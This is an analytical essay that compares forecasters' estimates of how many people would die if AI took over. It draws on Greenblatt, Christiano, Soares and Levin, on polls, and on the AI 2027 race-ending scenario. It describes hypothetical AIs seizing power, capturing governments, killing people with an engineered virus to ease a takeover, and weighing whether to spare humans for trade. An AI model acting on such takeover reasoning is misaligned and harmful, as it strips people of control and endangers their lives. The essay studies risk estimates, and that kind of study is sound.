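Doubling either risk has the same effect, but people disagree much more about whether the AI would have a reason to spare anyone. The last row reflects a reader on Redwood Research's site who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but couldn't put the chance of such a reason above 10–15%. Nearly all the mass deaths in that row would be extinctions, because most of them come from AIs with no reason to spare anyone. Changing this one number therefore brings Greenblatt's estimate close to Soares's view.

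Greenblatt thinks outside rewards contribute more to the 85% than kindness does, perhaps 60 to 40. In a later comment, he gave a 75% chance that someone would offer an AI enough to persuade it to keep people alive, provided the AI cares about such offers and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If AIs always cared about the offers, and the 75% was independent of his 35% chance of sufficient kindness, the chance of at least one of the two would be 84%. But Greenblatt agreed that they are correlated. If kindness towards weak strangers is rare, AIs are less likely to have it and fewer outsiders will want to reward it.

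Another of his readers thought trade was at most 50% likely to save people from something like death, and said only doubt about his own reasoning kept his estimate from going below 1%. Different buyers might want different things, such as pristine stored copies of people or a pleasant zoo, and an AI could find more buyers for a stored copy than for a living population. The largest part of Greenblatt's optimism therefore depends on the tastes of buyers nobody has observed.

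Deaths during the struggle for power hardly affect his estimate of the chance of extinction, but they greatly affect the expected number of deaths. If the struggle killed nobody, expected deaths would fall to about a third of humanity. If it killed 60% of people in the cases without extinction, expected deaths would rise to about three-quarters of humanity.

Greenblatt's figure for these deaths is fairly low partly because human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population. He also guesses that even a large nuclear war would kill less than 25% of people. One reader objected that coup leaders, unlike an AI, want people to rule over. A second reader thought that killing everyone to make a takeover easier was by far the most plausible route to extinction, because an engineered virus would make the rest of the AI's plan much more predictable. Greenblatt found this unclear, given how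 people might respond.

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that such scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how humanity is killed. As a physicist, he doubts that an AI could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to lower estimates of the risk from a weak AI working in secret, but it applies less to Consensus-1, which runs the factories and has captured the governments that would investigate.

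Greenblatt's estimates have also changed. In a 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely after a takeover. He later cut the 50% to 20%. After the discussion of his 2025 notes, he raised the chance that expansion would kill most people to 35% and the chance of something effectively like extinction to 25%. If the new 25% covers only expansion, as the context suggests, adding the other two risks brings his total back to about a third. None of these changes followed an observation of how AIs treat people they have defeated, because no such observations exist.

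### Christiano's coin flip

In 2023 Christiano wrote that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was "more like a 50% than a 99%". *Billions* could mean a quarter of humanity, so this isn't an estimate of extinction. His fuller breakdown, in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, gave a 22% chance of takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one, which implies that a takeover would kill most people half the time. He gave a further 9% chance that most people would die for other reasons soon after powerful AI arrived.

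Christiano became far more alarmed about takeover in 2026, but his public warnings that November don't include a new figure for deaths if AI takes over. In *Driverless*, Wells's (2026) report on his Toronto lectures, Christiano puts the chance of takeover within three years at roughly even if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He says it is "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition or shortly afterwards, which is close to his wording in 2023. The report's subtitle, that AI will probably kill most of us, is a stronger claim than the remarks Wells quotes.

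Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports another line from the lectures: most people in the room would most likely die "because of an AI accident". This implies a rough lower limit for Christiano's estimate of the risk. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so AI would need at least a 20% chance of killing someone there to be their most likely cause of death. A 50% chance of takeover and a 50% chance of dying in one would give 25%. His old figure is therefore still consistent with the new warning, but so are higher figures.

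His other recent numbers are for takeover alone or combine death with other harms, so they don't show how likely a takeover would be to kill people. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes him as giving maybe a 20% chance that within a year people can't go about life normally because they are dead or enslaved, or because of collateral damage.

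### The case for near certainty

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". This claim combines the chance that AI takes over with the chance that people die if that happens.

In his exchange with Christiano, Soares said he was not arguing with high confidence that humans wouldn't get a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. But in every future he found plausible, humanity first went through something he would count "pretty squarely" as death. Part of his disagreement with other forecasters is therefore about whether a person restored from a scan has survived. Greenblatt also counts an unwanted upload as a death, so he and Soares mainly disagree about whether the AI would have a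 reason to leave people physically alive.

Levin reached a high figure in 2026 with different arguments. He expects an AI takeover to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. One of his arguments is that defences fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He also compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill around half the passengers. Similarly, he thinks only a narrow range of abilities and motives would lead an AI to kill half of humanity.

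Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate how many galaxies it could gain or lose. Current models often defy people after slipping into a hallucinatory or malicious persona, and he thinks a superintelligence might turn on humanity in a similar state, even at great risk to itself.

Overall, he gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He calculates that if AI took over, around 89% of people would die in expectation. This follows from his other figures if takeovers are exactly the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, and if half of people die on average in the 8% of cases (29 plus 4, divided by 37).

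That excludes a takeover in which nearly everyone lives, even though AI 2027 describes one in 2029. If 10 of Levin's 63 points were such takeovers, his figure would fall to about 70%. His arguments are good reasons to expect few intermediate outcomes, but they don't show that an AI in power would choose to kill people.

### Polls and surveys

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, which ran on the Effective Altruism Forum from 30 December 2025, asked for the chance of mass loss of life given artificial general intelligence (AGI) and, separately, for the chance of "disempowerment without mass loss of life". The median answer to both was 15%. The equal medians are at most weak support for Christiano's 50%, because only 12 people answered the question about mass death and between five and seven answered the other. Mass death from AI also need not involve a takeover.

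The poll was more informative about what people mean by *doom*. It listed 11 outcomes, including a thousand people kept on a space station forever, and everyone frozen until the Earth recovers from the AI's industry. Participants picked the mildest one they would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 who answered did not count losing control to AIs as doom. One commenter rejected most of the middle outcomes as unstable, arguing that people who are powerless, useless and in the way "just end up dead".

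A larger survey doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment. In February 2026, people attending a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question includes causes other than AI, and the answers don't show how many people would die if AIs took over. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant risk, while another thought that extinction was likely to follow disempowerment. The organisers had invited people who already worked on such risks, so the sample leans towards concern.

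News reports also often merge extinction and loss of control. Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Benthall (2026) mocks the phrase in his title, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, which he attributes to Samuel Marks, and asks what outcomes are similarly bad. Permanent enslavement is one possible answer, but readers can't tell from a single probability for the whole phrase how much of the risk is death.

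### Greenblatt's estimate in the race ending

Greenblatt's figures cover every kind of takeover, including desperate ones by weak AIs. In the race ending, Consensus-1 is secure and probably patient, has no rival, and is expanding quickly over the Earth. His estimate changes if we assume all this but leave open what Consensus-1 does with people.

The risk of deaths from the struggle for power falls the most, because Consensus-1 has already won. There is still a small risk that it would kill humans to remove any remaining threat.

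A small reason to spare people should also be more likely to be enough, since impatience and a race between AIs are two of the three ways it could fail. But Greenblatt's allowance for AIs that don't want to expand quickly no longer applies, which raises the danger slightly.

The risk from active motives probably rises a little, given Agent-4's taste for human-like approval.

It is harder to tell how the race ending changes the chance that Consensus-1 has no reason to spare people. AI 2027 describes Agent-4 as having approximately no concern for people, which would push the chance of extinction well above Greenblatt's figure, but it says in a footnote that some concern is quite plausible. Greenblatt also thinks the AIs in the race ending could probably have made acausal trades well before they killed anyone. Weaker AIs might kill people before they had the time or computing power to consider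 such trades.

Outcomes in which some people die but not everyone are less likely in this scenario. Levin's argument about defences hardly applies, since people don't resist, but his point about narrow ranges does. An AI with complete control is unlikely to kill half of humanity by accident, and any reason it had to spare four billion people would usually be enough to spare the rest. The expected share of people killed would therefore be closer to the chance of extinction than in Greenblatt's general estimate. Both that share and the chance of extinction would depend mostly on whether Consensus-1 had any reason to keep people alive.

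### Whether the difference matters

Greenblatt doesn't think these estimates should change many decisions. On typical views, he writes, it shouldn't matter much whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people in expectation, or whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%. People would lose control of their future either way, and that future would probably be much worse. In 2023, Christiano similarly said that the chance of billions of deaths was unacceptably high whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, and that he also cared about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, not just about whether people die.

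The forum poll gives some support to this. The median participant thought it unacceptable to develop AGI if the chance of doom was 1% or more, though very few people answered. If doom means extinction and only a takeover could cause it, the limit for the chance of takeover would be about 1.1% if 90% of takeovers end in extinction, and 4% if 25% do. Anyone who thinks takeover is more likely than 4% would reach the same decision with either figure.

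But the number of deaths can change the decision for people who mind losing control less. One participant would accept a fairly high chance of doom if most of it was a mild form of disempowerment, because the AI would probably still help to end poverty and ageing. For that person, it matters a great deal whether a takeover kills 10% of people or 90%. The difference could also affect which precautions are worth taking. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without preventing an eventual takeover.

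Shulman objected that it is deceptive to frighten people into supporting a cause by falsely claiming that everyone will almost certainly die. Most people care more about their own deaths than about the distant future, so such a claim could win support from people who would otherwise care less about the cause. He compared it to climate activists falsely saying that missing the next emissions target will soon kill 100% of humans. He thought the risk of drifting into such a claim was greater for Soares, who cares much more about the distant future than about the deaths and for whom the claim is convenient.

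Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. His post was about what an indifferent AI would do, and he acknowledged that showing AIs will be indifferent takes a further argument. He also suspected that people who say they care mainly about themselves and their families would change their minds on reflection. That may be true, but people deciding today whether to support a ban on superintelligence haven't yet reflected in that way. Shulman's point holds even if Greenblatt is right that the policy should be the same, because people who support the right policy still deserve an accurate account of the danger.
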